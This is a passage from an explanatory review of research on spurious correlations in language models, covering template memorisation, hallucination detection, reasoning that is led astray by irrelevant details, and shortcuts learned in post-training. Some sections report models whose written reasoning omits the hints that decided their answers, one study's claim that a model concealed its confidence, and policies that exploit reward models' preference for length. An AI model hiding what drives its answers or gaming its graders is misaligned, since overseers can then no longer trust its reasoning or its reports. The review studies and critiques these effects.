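Three of the four models did much worse with the unfamiliar templates. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on NLI hardly changed with any of the wordings, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as memorisation. On tweets, its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.22 with antonyms but rose from 0.50 to 0.67 with paraphrases. All its tweet scores are close to multiples of one sixth or one ninth, so they may come from only a few prompts.

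GPT-4o's results are also hard to explain by sentence patterns alone. On NLI with familiar templates, it scored 0.89 when the instructions were nonsense and 0.44 when they contained synonyms, although both versions kept the same pattern.

The way the researchers sorted the templates is a larger problem. If a model gets an example wrong with one template, it will probably also get it wrong when a few words in that template change, whatever the reason for the mistake. Any model sensitive to wording would therefore show a drop. The results confirm that wording matters, but not that the models had linked particular patterns with particular subjects. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

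Some answers suggest that a model was responding to a familiar type of question instead of the one in the prompt. When Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini what the attitude of a cheerful tweet was *not*, it answered "positive". They also found that relying on sentence patterns can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so this reliance matters for security as well as accuracy.

### Confident answers about people who don't exist

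Names can also be spurious cues. People whose surnames end in "-kov" are more likely than most to have been born in Russia, but many were born elsewhere. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied how such correlations affect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model.

Researchers invented 20,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and trained small language models from scratch on descriptions of 10,000 of them. A person's surname determined a fact with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers picked the fact at random, so a higher ρ made the correlation between surnames and facts stronger. If ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 possible cities, guessing from the surname gives the right birthplace 90.1% of the time.

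The researchers then asked the models where people were born. Some came from the training text. The researchers created the others by changing a middle name, so the models could only make up their birthplaces. They tested whether several standard detectors could use signs of uncertainty in a model's output, or patterns in its internal activity, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Some detectors worked well when ρ was zero, but most did badly when it was 0.9. The same thing happened with SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights, after further training on the invented people.

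Linking a fact to the wording of the question instead of to the surname also weakened detection. One detector, which measured how predictable the text was to the model, was almost perfect without the correlation but much worse when the correlation was strong.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unknown people. As the correlation grew stronger, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about people they had learned about. Larger models, up to about a billion weights, did no better. At the one model size examined more closely, nearly all the lost accuracy on known people came from unnecessary refusals, not false answers. The correlation made it harder for the model to tell known people from unknown ones.

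A simplified calculation shows why confidence is a poor guide here. Suppose every answer is +1 or −1. In one part of the data, a cue predicts the answer 99% of the time, and in the rest the answers are random. Where the cue predicts +1, the best prediction is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

For a new example in the random part, the best prediction is 0. A detector might flag any answer whose confidence (the size of the prediction) is below some threshold. This works in the random part, where the model can be confident only about examples it has memorised. In the part with the cue, a model that has learned the correlation will have a confidence near 0.98 even on new examples, so no threshold below 0.98 will flag them. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this result for kernel regression, a method that approximates very wide neural networks. A model that only memorised its training data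 would be easy to check, but it could not generalise.

A guess from the surname would be right about nine times in ten for a new person from the same population, so the model's high confidence isn't unreasonable. But that confidence isn't evidence that the model has information about this particular person.

Wang and colleagues then tested four existing models, including GPT-5, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They could not control the correlations in these models' training text, so they estimated them from Wikipedia. For the things named in a question and in the model's answer, they divided the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. When this overlap was greater, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often over ten attempts. For the two smaller models, the detectors also became less accurate, and most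 were barely better than guessing on the group of questions with the greatest overlap.

One question asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. "Computer scientist" had an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer, about eight times its overlap with the right one. But Adve's name also had more overlap with the wrong answer (0.0006 against 0.0002), so her profession was not the only possible cue. The evidence from existing models is generally weaker than the evidence from the invented people, because the overlap depends on the answer the model chose and may be correlated with other differences between questions.

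### Signs of truth that depend on wording

Truth detectors based on a model's internal activity rely on true and false statements producing different activity. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether this difference survives changes in wording. They studied ten models from four families, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

One study used three methods to separate true statements from false ones. Two were small classifiers, known as probes, trained on the model's internal activity at the end of a statement. The third was to ask the model whether the statement was true and compare the probabilities of its two possible answers. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals.

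The researchers then added typing errors or stray punctuation, changed the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the statements, or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gives to each token uᵢ in turn. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. For OLMo, whose training text is public, perplexity was a good indicator of how often a statement's phrases appeared in that text.

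True and false statements became harder to separate as the statements became less familiar. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the old probes' failure to transfer does not fully explain this drop in separability. The drop was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test as for the full set.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. With one type of probe, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline (a standardised slope of −1.53). The slope for a Gemma model with 4 billion weights was only −0.07. But when the researchers asked the Llama models directly whether statements were true, the larger ones were slightly more robust.

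Familiarity does not explain all the results. Translation hardly changed perplexity but caused a larger drop than that small change would predict. Negation had little effect on perplexity or the non-linear probe. Some topics with the most familiar wording, such as US history, were among the least robust, while electrical engineering was less familiar but more robust. Haller and colleagues therefore suggest that more training text on a topic may not be enough to make a model's knowledge of it robust.

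Unlike HANS, this test has no cue that points to the wrong answer, so it cannot show that the models used a particular shortcut. Some of the changes are also unlike anything most users would write. The probes use only the activity at the last token, and several of the changes can affect which token comes last, so part of the drop may come from the method. The study is better evidence that internal signs of truth are fragile than that the model has lost the underlying fact.

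### Common answers and common tasks

Well before these studies, researchers had found that language models make more mistakes when the right answer is an unusual piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this from the models' training in autoregression, which means predicting each next word from the words before it. A model that has learned to do this well is more likely to produce common text, even in a task where how common the answer is should not matter.

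In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. It got 51% of the messages right when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words, even though the same procedure solves both.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer, given the coded message, is proportional to

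P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first term measures how well the answer fits the message, and the second measures how common the answer is. For a perfect decoder, the first term is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. A language model estimates the fit imperfectly, so the second term can affect its answer. If it estimates that "chanted" fits a coded word ten times as well as "changed", but that "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence, it will give "changed" five times the probability of "chanted".

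*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of an earlier study, includes a case where GPT-4 decoded a sentence and replaced an unlikely word with a more likely one. The coded sentence said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote that they "were changed". The more likely word is usually the right one in ordinary text, but this correlation breaks when someone encodes an odd sentence.

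Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. Shifting letters 13 places in the alphabet is a popular way to hide spoilers online, and it appears over 100 times as often in internet text as shifting them 12. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and less than 3% on each of the other 22, so it had apparently not learned a general method for decoding them. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, but it was also noticeably more accurate at 13.

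These experiments used plain prompts, and McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely cases are harder for the models, not impossible. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. For instance, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters.

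The differences returned on harder tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on the 13-place cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more intermediate text before giving unlikely answers. Even in the acronym task, where its accuracy was almost the same on both versions, it wrote far more for the rare version.

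o1 is now two years old, so these scores say little about current models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), every researcher interviewed accepted that failures of earlier reasoning models may not carry over to the newest ones.

More recent experiments with controlled training text suggest that rare patterns can still be harder to learn, but that larger models and further training can help. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), which added examples of a task to pretraining text at a chosen frequency, larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), small models learned from games in which a player sometimes had to give up on a failing approach and switch to another. When switching was rare in the training text, later training that rewarded success made it rarer still. With four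 to eight times as much of this training, though, models could learn switches that they had never learned with the original amount.

Larger models did better on rare tasks but not on the planted sentence patterns. These results are compatible because a rare task still gives a model some examples to learn from, while the fine-tuning data for the sentence patterns contained no exceptions.

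## Does reasoning before answering free a model from shortcuts?

Reasoning before answering helps a model resist some shortcuts, but it does not free the model from them. It can help because each written step becomes part of the text the model works from. For example, in a pair from HANS, a model that answers immediately may wrongly judge that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor" because the sentences share words. If the model first writes that the money came from the actor, that step is evidence against "entailment".

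But a cue may determine the model's answer before it reasons, and the steps it writes may only justify that answer. Reasoning can also bring in an irrelevant detail that the model would have ignored if it had answered directly. In the HANS tests described earlier, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on one type of pair and lowered it on another. Comparing a reasoning model such as Grok 4.7 with models that answer directly cannot show whether reasoning reduces reliance on shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways. Better experiments use one model and vary the question, the amount of reasoning or the steps themselves.

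### Irrelevant details in arithmetic problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) make a well-known argument in *GSM-Symbolic* that written reasoning is mostly pattern matching. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The models saw eight worked examples and reasoned step by step.

In a variant called GSM-NoOp, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and a small Llama 3 model subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

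| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models had trained on problems containing only necessary information. If so, the models had learned a spurious correlation, namely that a number in a maths problem is nearly always needed to solve it. Writing out the steps did not prevent the mistake, because the models made it in one of those steps. Some models did no better after seeing eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra clause, though others improved a good deal. The researchers hypothesised that language models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data.

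Critics challenged both the statistics and the questions. Most of the models had also scored lower when only the names and numbers changed, and Mirzadeh and colleagues treated this as further evidence of fragile reasoning. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected to the significance test behind this result, which treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact. But a model that gets 90% right in the long run could easily score anything from 84% to 96% on 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that the differences are not significant under the test Ivanova and colleagues prefer. This objection doesn't explain the much larger drops on GSM-NoOp.

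The second criticism is that many of the "irrelevant" clauses may be relevant. Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses a reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses, and accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and accepted only 117. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change his total.

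On the 117 accepted questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each lost at most two percentage points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o had lost 32 points in the original study, so newer models can't fully explain the better results.

However, the filter may have removed clear questions as well as ambiguous ones. If language models tend to treat certain irrelevant details as relevant, GPT-5.5 will probably do the same when it judges the clauses, and will discard the questions that expose the weakness. Using Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, also with no clear drop, but it is a language model too. Human judges would be a better check. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* defends the models on the grounds that nobody would mention unusually small fruit unless it mattered. This is a weak defence of the answer 185,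 because small kiwis still count towards the total. Unclear questions probably explain much of the original drop, but perhaps not all of it.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

If reasoning lets a model check a cue against the facts, more reasoning should help more. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where more reasoning makes models do worse. They tested nine reasoning models in two main ways. In one, they set an amount of reasoning and told most models in the prompt that they must use all of it. In the other, they let the model choose how long to reason, then ranked five answers to each question from shortest to longest reasoning.

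One task was to count two things, so the correct answer was always two. The prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange" and end with a question about how many fruits you have. One to five irrelevant statements, such as a claim about probabilities, separated the opening from the question.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but in both setups its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 30%, but only when no reasoning length was set. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier, perhaps partly because it wrote less. When the distractors were Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% with a large reasoning allowance, whereas o3's rose with more reasoning.

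In the written reasoning, models focused on the distractors, turned to the simple answer, then went back to the distractors. The mistakes seem to come from using every piece of information in the prompt, much as in the kiwi problem. Distractors about philosophy or cognitive biases did almost no harm, so a distractor apparently has to look like part of a calculation to cause mistakes.

The results for DeepSeek R1 don't establish that longer reasoning caused the errors. A model may write more when it is already failing to solve a problem, so its longest answers would be its least accurate even if the extra reasoning did no harm. On the same study's logic puzzles, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini gave less accurate answers at greater lengths when they chose the length themselves, but a larger reasoning allowance raised their accuracy. The evidence that longer reasoning causes errors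 is stronger for Opus 4 on the counting task, because its accuracy also fell as the researchers raised its allowance, even when they told the model it didn't have to use the full amount.

Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. In one, they told models that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one. Models often remarked on the resemblance to the birthday paradox and tried to apply its solution. With a set reasoning allowance, adding distractors tended to *raise* accuracy, especially for o3, probably because it made the puzzle harder to recognise. The misleading cue here is the familiar wording, which usually accompanies a difficult problem, and the models reasoned as if this problem were difficult too.

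A third task is closer to the spurious correlations in earlier sections. The models predicted students' grades from features such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades, while several other features had little or none. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave the less useful features only slightly too much weight. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress.

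Sleep and stress are plausible influences on grades, so they are easy to bring into a written argument. A simplified calculation shows the cost of giving such a feature weight. Put the features on a common scale, and assume that sleep is unrelated to both study and grades. If a prediction gives study the weight a and sleep the weight b, its correlation with the grades is

0.73a / √(a² + b²)

This is 0.73 if the prediction ignores sleep, but only 0.52 if it gives the two features equal weight.

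Adding a few examples to the prompt largely solved the problem. With the records and grades of eight or sixteen other students, all the models made smaller errors, and longer reasoning hurt only o3-mini. The models found the most similar students in the examples and based their predictions on those students' grades. The examples were chosen at random from the real data, so they provided evidence about which features mattered, whereas those in the film review experiments introduced a misleading cue.

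Even without examples, the effect did not hold for every model. With a fixed reasoning budget, three of the nine models became consistently worse at predicting grades, while Qwen3-32B improved.

The same paper also found no decline on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K and a version of it with irrelevant information added. The three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning on these problems, so a decline at greater lengths remains possible. On nine older tasks known for causing errors in larger models, more reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. In one of these tasks, the prompt contained many algebra problems with the same answer, followed by a similar problem with a different answer. Most models were nearly perfect on tasks of this kind.

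Gema and colleagues designed their main tasks to find declines. Their results are therefore good evidence that extra reasoning can make a model rely more on a misleading feature, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Cues that the written reasoning leaves out

In the counting and grade tasks, a reader could see the distracting feature in the model's reasoning, but other cues leave no such trace. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that the order of the options in a multiple-choice question could sway a model's answer, while the model gave other reasons for its choice in its written steps. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models, too, do not always mention the hints they use, such as a statement in the prompt that a professor thinks the answer is C.

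This makes the written steps an unreliable place to look for shortcuts. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* proposes looking at timing instead. A model that works out an answer should become more certain as it goes along. One that has taken the answer from a hint should be certain almost from the start. The method has four steps:

1. Cut off the written reasoning at the end of a step.
2. Add a marker that makes the model answer immediately.
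3. Measure how concentrated its probabilities are, using C = Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token.
4. Repeat this after every step and combine the results into one score, which is high if the model committed early.

If four answers are equally likely, C is −1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, C is −0.17. Calculating C does not require knowing the right answer or what the hint was.

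The researchers tried this on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one experiment, the prompt attributed the right answer to a Stanford professor. The early-commitment score separated shortcut answers, which were right only with the hint, from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83 on maths problems, but only 0.64 to 0.71 on questions about code. In another experiment, the researchers hid the answer in the question's number, which the models had learned to use during extra training. The AUC on maths was 0.86 to 0.94. GPT-4o, which looked for shortcuts by reading the written reasoning, did worse in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly.

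Asking a model about its confidence worked badly. On maths problems with the professor's hint, one model's estimates of whether its answer would pass gave an AUC of 0.28, so it tended to report *less* confidence when it had used the hint. The paper interprets this as the model concealing its confidence. A simpler explanation is that the shortcut answers come from questions the model gets wrong without help, which are harder for it, so low confidence is appropriate. If so, the early commitment is also stronger evidence of a shortcut, because one would normally expect a model to take longer to settle on an answer to a hard question.

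Early commitment to an answer is weaker evidence of a shortcut on easy questions, where a model may be certain from the start because it can answer without a hint. The maths experiments used only challenging problems. A detector for everyday use would need to distinguish answers the model can reach unaided from those it takes from a hint, and an early rise in certainty is not enough to do that.

### How training can teach a model to skip its own steps

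A model's written steps can be correct and still have no effect on its answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, showed how ordinary next-word training can produce this. They trained very small language models from scratch on arithmetic. Each example had a problem, one written step and an answer:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so −1 becomes 96. The researchers put random errors into a fraction ε₁ of the problems and a fraction ε₂ of the written steps, but kept each original problem's correct answer.

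After training, the researchers changed the written step but not the problem. If the step now reads 40 − 19, a model that follows it will answer 21, while a model that skips it and calculates from the problem will still answer 96.

When the reasoning steps in the training data contained few errors, the models followed the steps. Once the errors passed a certain threshold, the models rapidly switched to skipping the steps. This threshold was higher when the problems also contained more errors.

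This happens because training favours whichever source predicts the answer better. If 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps contain errors, calculating from the step gives the right answer about 90% of the time, and calculating from the problem about 99%. With these error rates, the model first learned to follow the step. Its predictions then became uncertain when the problem and the step disagreed, and it finally learned to ignore the step.

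When there were no errors, following the written steps and skipping them both always gave the right answer, yet the models still followed the steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, because following a step takes one operation and skipping it takes two. When they made the problems longer, so that skipping took three operations, the models tolerated more errors before they switched to skipping. The bias that leads image networks to rely on backgrounds is therefore useful here, because it keeps the answer dependent on the written reasoning.

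These models had to write only one step and were not trained with reinforcement learning, which is now a standard way to improve reasoning in language models. Skipping the step made them more accurate in this experiment because the steps were unreliable, so skipping a step is not in itself a shortcut. But once a model's answer no longer depends on its steps, even correct steps can't stop a misleading cue from determining the answer.

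### Making the answer follow the steps

Existing language models' answers also depend only partly on the reasoning they write. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning on GSM8K with other text and measured how many answers were still right. The last column shows the results of a method meant to make the answer depend more on the reasoning steps.

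| Reasoning before the answer | Ordinary method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | Not applicable |
| The model's own | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| Correct steps from the dataset | 94.9% | 95.8% |
| Steps from a different problem | 43.4% | 27.8% |

When given reasoning steps from a different problem, the model still answered 43.4% of the questions correctly, not much below its score with no reasoning. It could evidently get many answers directly from the question. Yamaguchi calls this a query shortcut, although a sensible person would also ignore irrelevant steps. The shortcut becomes harmful when the steps are right but something in the question points to the wrong answer.

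The modified method changes decoding, the process that turns a model's probabilities into text, and needs no further training. For each possible next token y, it calculates the probability with and without the written steps, then combines them:

score(y) = P(y | question, steps) × [P(y | question, steps) / P(y | question)]^α

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and Yamaguchi used 1. In an invented example, the model favours "12" over "15" by 0.60 to 0.30 when given only the question. Adding reasoning steps that support "15" changes this to 0.50 against 0.45, so the ordinary method still gives "12". The modified scores are 0.50 × 0.50/0.60 = 0.42 for "12" and 0.45 × 0.45/0.30 = 0.68 for "15", so the answer changes to "15".

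Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks tested with Qwen3-8B, by ten percentage points on MATH, a set of harder problems, and by two points or less on the others. To find out where the gains came from, Yamaguchi had people check the model's reasoning on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The reasoning was correct for 1,201 questions, but the ordinary method still answered 33 of these incorrectly. The new method corrected ten of those 33 answers and made none of the right answers wrong. It corrected no answers on the 118 questions with faulty reasoning.

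The method can therefore help when a model reasons correctly but then gives an answer that doesn't match its conclusion. It helps little with mistakes like the one in the kiwi problem, where the reasoning steps already included the unnecessary subtraction.

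## Do preference training, reward training and imperfect labels teach new shortcuts?

Post-training can teach a language model new shortcuts, because good answers often share superficial traits and a model can learn those traits instead of what makes the answers good. For example, if the better answers to medical questions usually end with advice to see a doctor, a model may learn to add that advice to all its answers. Experiments confirm that this can happen, although many cues that researchers planted in training data have had little effect.

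Post-training takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives each one a reward. Training then makes the highly rewarded answers more likely.

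### How a trait can spread when nobody rewards it

A trait can become more common during reinforcement learning even if the grader ignores it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a population:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait in each answer, w is the relative weight that training gives the answer, and w̄ is the average weight. The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to get more weight.

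Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are right, and that 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones begin by restating the question. The grader checks only whether an answer is right, and one training step gives right answers twice the weight of wrong ones. The average weight is 1.5, and the covariance between an answer's weight and whether it restates the question is 0.05. The share of answers that restate the question therefore rises by 0.05/1.5, from 50% to about 53%.

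*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* includes a toy experiment in which the reward depended only on an action's quality, not on whether the action had a particular trait. The trait still spread when it was positively correlated with quality, and it became rarer when the correlation was negative. A trait that appeared in none of the actions could not spread.

In the invented example, the share of answers that restate the question would level off at 60% once every answer was right, because restating would no longer correlate with a higher reward. If the grader also gave extra credit for restating the question, the share could keep rising to 100%. A shortcut used by the grader can therefore do more harm than a correlation the grader ignores.

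### Answer length

The best-known shortcut of this kind is to write longer answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The model in training, called the policy, then learns to write answers that get high scores.

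Suppose people choose the longer answer in 80% of pairs because fuller answers tend to contain more of what they need. The reward model can also judge content roughly, and its judgement matches people's choices in 75% of pairs. If the two cues' errors are independent, the best-fitting reward model adds ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 points for better content and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 points for greater length. A longer answer therefore scores 0.29 points higher than a shorter one with better content.

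This reward model predicts people's choices correctly in 80% of new pairs from the same source, so a held-out test would not expose the problem. The correlation breaks when developers train a policy against the reward model. The policy can gain up to 1.39 points by padding an answer without improving the content, and the reward model's training data included no comparisons of such padded answers. Training the policy therefore produces the unfamiliar data on which the shortcut fails, whereas in the cow and camel example that data came from photos taken in a new place.

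*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) lists longer answers as a known side effect of preference training. In an earlier study of three public preference datasets, Prasann Singhal and other colleagues found that much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement on their final evaluations. Either the evaluations also favoured length, or some of the longer answers were more helpful.

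Language models that judge other models' answers can also favor longer answers. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares two models' answers. One model's win rate was 23% when they told it to be concise and 64% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. Adjusting the scores for length brought the benchmark's ranking of models closer to a ranking based on people's votes. These reward models and judges are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how strong the bias is in current ones.

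Length is only sometimes a spurious feature. A longer answer may be better when the user wants a full explanation and worse when they want a phone number, so a reward model needs to weight length according to the request.

### Imitation and preference training compared

Shuieh and colleagues planted patterns in training data to compare SFT with two kinds of preference training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. In one version of each dataset, 10% of the examples had the planted pattern, and in the other 90% did. The table shows average accuracy for three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights, as the share rose from 10% to 90%:

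| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: good answers contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: the result is always from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a passage: good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a passage: the answer is in the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
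| Questions about a passage: the preferred response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Following instructions: good answers use only three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

DPO and KTO were more accurate on maths, while SFT was more accurate on most of the questions about a passage. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that comparing good and bad solutions helps with numerical reasoning, and imitating whole answers helps a model attend to the passage.

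However, most of the differences between methods were already present at 10%, so they are not good evidence about robustness. The change from 10% to 90% is more relevant, and SFT had the largest changes in both directions. This could be because SFT changed the models more. It made three passes through the data instead of one, at a learning rate four to seven times as high.

The small changes in several rows don't show that the models ignored the planted pattern, because a model that puts an unnecessary date in every answer can still answer every question correctly. To detect this shortcut, the researchers would have had to count the unnecessary dates. The word pattern was also a weak test, since most English solutions contain "the" or "in".

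### Searching the web for no reason

Shortcuts that leave the final answer unchanged are also a problem for agents, models that can use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the tool use itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The agent could search the web or run Python code, and it received a reward only for a correct final answer.

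In each training run, Yang and colleagues added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. They then tested the agent on new maths problems with and without the cue. Web search was no use for these problems, so any extra searching was due to the cue.

| Cue | Search rate on DeepMath, without → with cue | Search rate on GSM8K, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Label imitating a web index | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
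| Tag reading "reference" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

The web-index label raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. A developer who checked only the answers would probably have missed the problem. The instruction about tags lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, more than the 9.5% search rate could explain, so it must also have hurt accuracy in some other way.

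Yang and colleagues ran the reverse experiment by adding code-related cues, such as the first line of a Python script, to the maths problems. On factual questions, these cues had barely more effect than they had on agents trained without them, even though they were as closely tied to one kind of question as before.

They explain the difference by arguing that a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. Their explanation makes sense if searching led to rewards on factual questions, because training would then reinforce searching in response to whatever those prompts had in common, including the label. If running code brought little extra reward, training would have done little to reinforce it.

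The code cues might also have failed because they were worse cues, so Yang and colleagues swapped the cues between the factual questions and the maths problems. Code cues on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search. Search cues on the maths problems had no meaningful effect on unnecessary Python use. A strong shortcut therefore seems to have required both successful learning and a cue whose meaning fitted the tool. The agent probably associated web indexes with searching before this training.

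The evidence that competence matters is limited, because it comes from one model that improved on one task and not on another. The model could already solve about half of the maths problems, so it had some competence at maths but didn't improve during training. Training also lasted only about two passes through the questions, and a longer run might have taught the agent to follow a cue that didn't fit the tool.

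Exceptions weakened the shortcut. When 80% of the questions with the tag instruction were factual, the instruction still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, the instruction made no difference. Yang and colleagues trained only one agent at each level, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Penalising unnecessary tool calls during training also removed the effect.

### Labels from a weaker model

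Developers often train one model on labels or answers produced by another. The student may learn any shortcut the teacher uses, but a student with better pretraining can also become more accurate than its teacher. This improvement over the teacher is called weak-to-strong generalisation, and it matters to researchers who expect that people will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

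Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied when the student overcomes the teacher's shortcut. Their teacher learns from labelled examples and then labels a larger pool of examples for the student. Let l be the share of minority examples, such as cows on sand, in the teacher's training data, u their share in the pool, and t their share in the test data. In a simplified linear model, the part of the teacher's error that comes from the spurious correlation is proportional to

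(t − l)² M

where M measures how different the two groups look to the teacher. If the pool is large and the student represents the background in a way unrelated to the teacher's, the corresponding error for the student is

(u − l)² M

Suppose the teacher learned from data with 10% minority examples, and the test data contain 50%. The teacher's error is then 0.16M. The student's error is zero if the pool also contains 10% minority examples, but equals the teacher's if the pool contains 50%.

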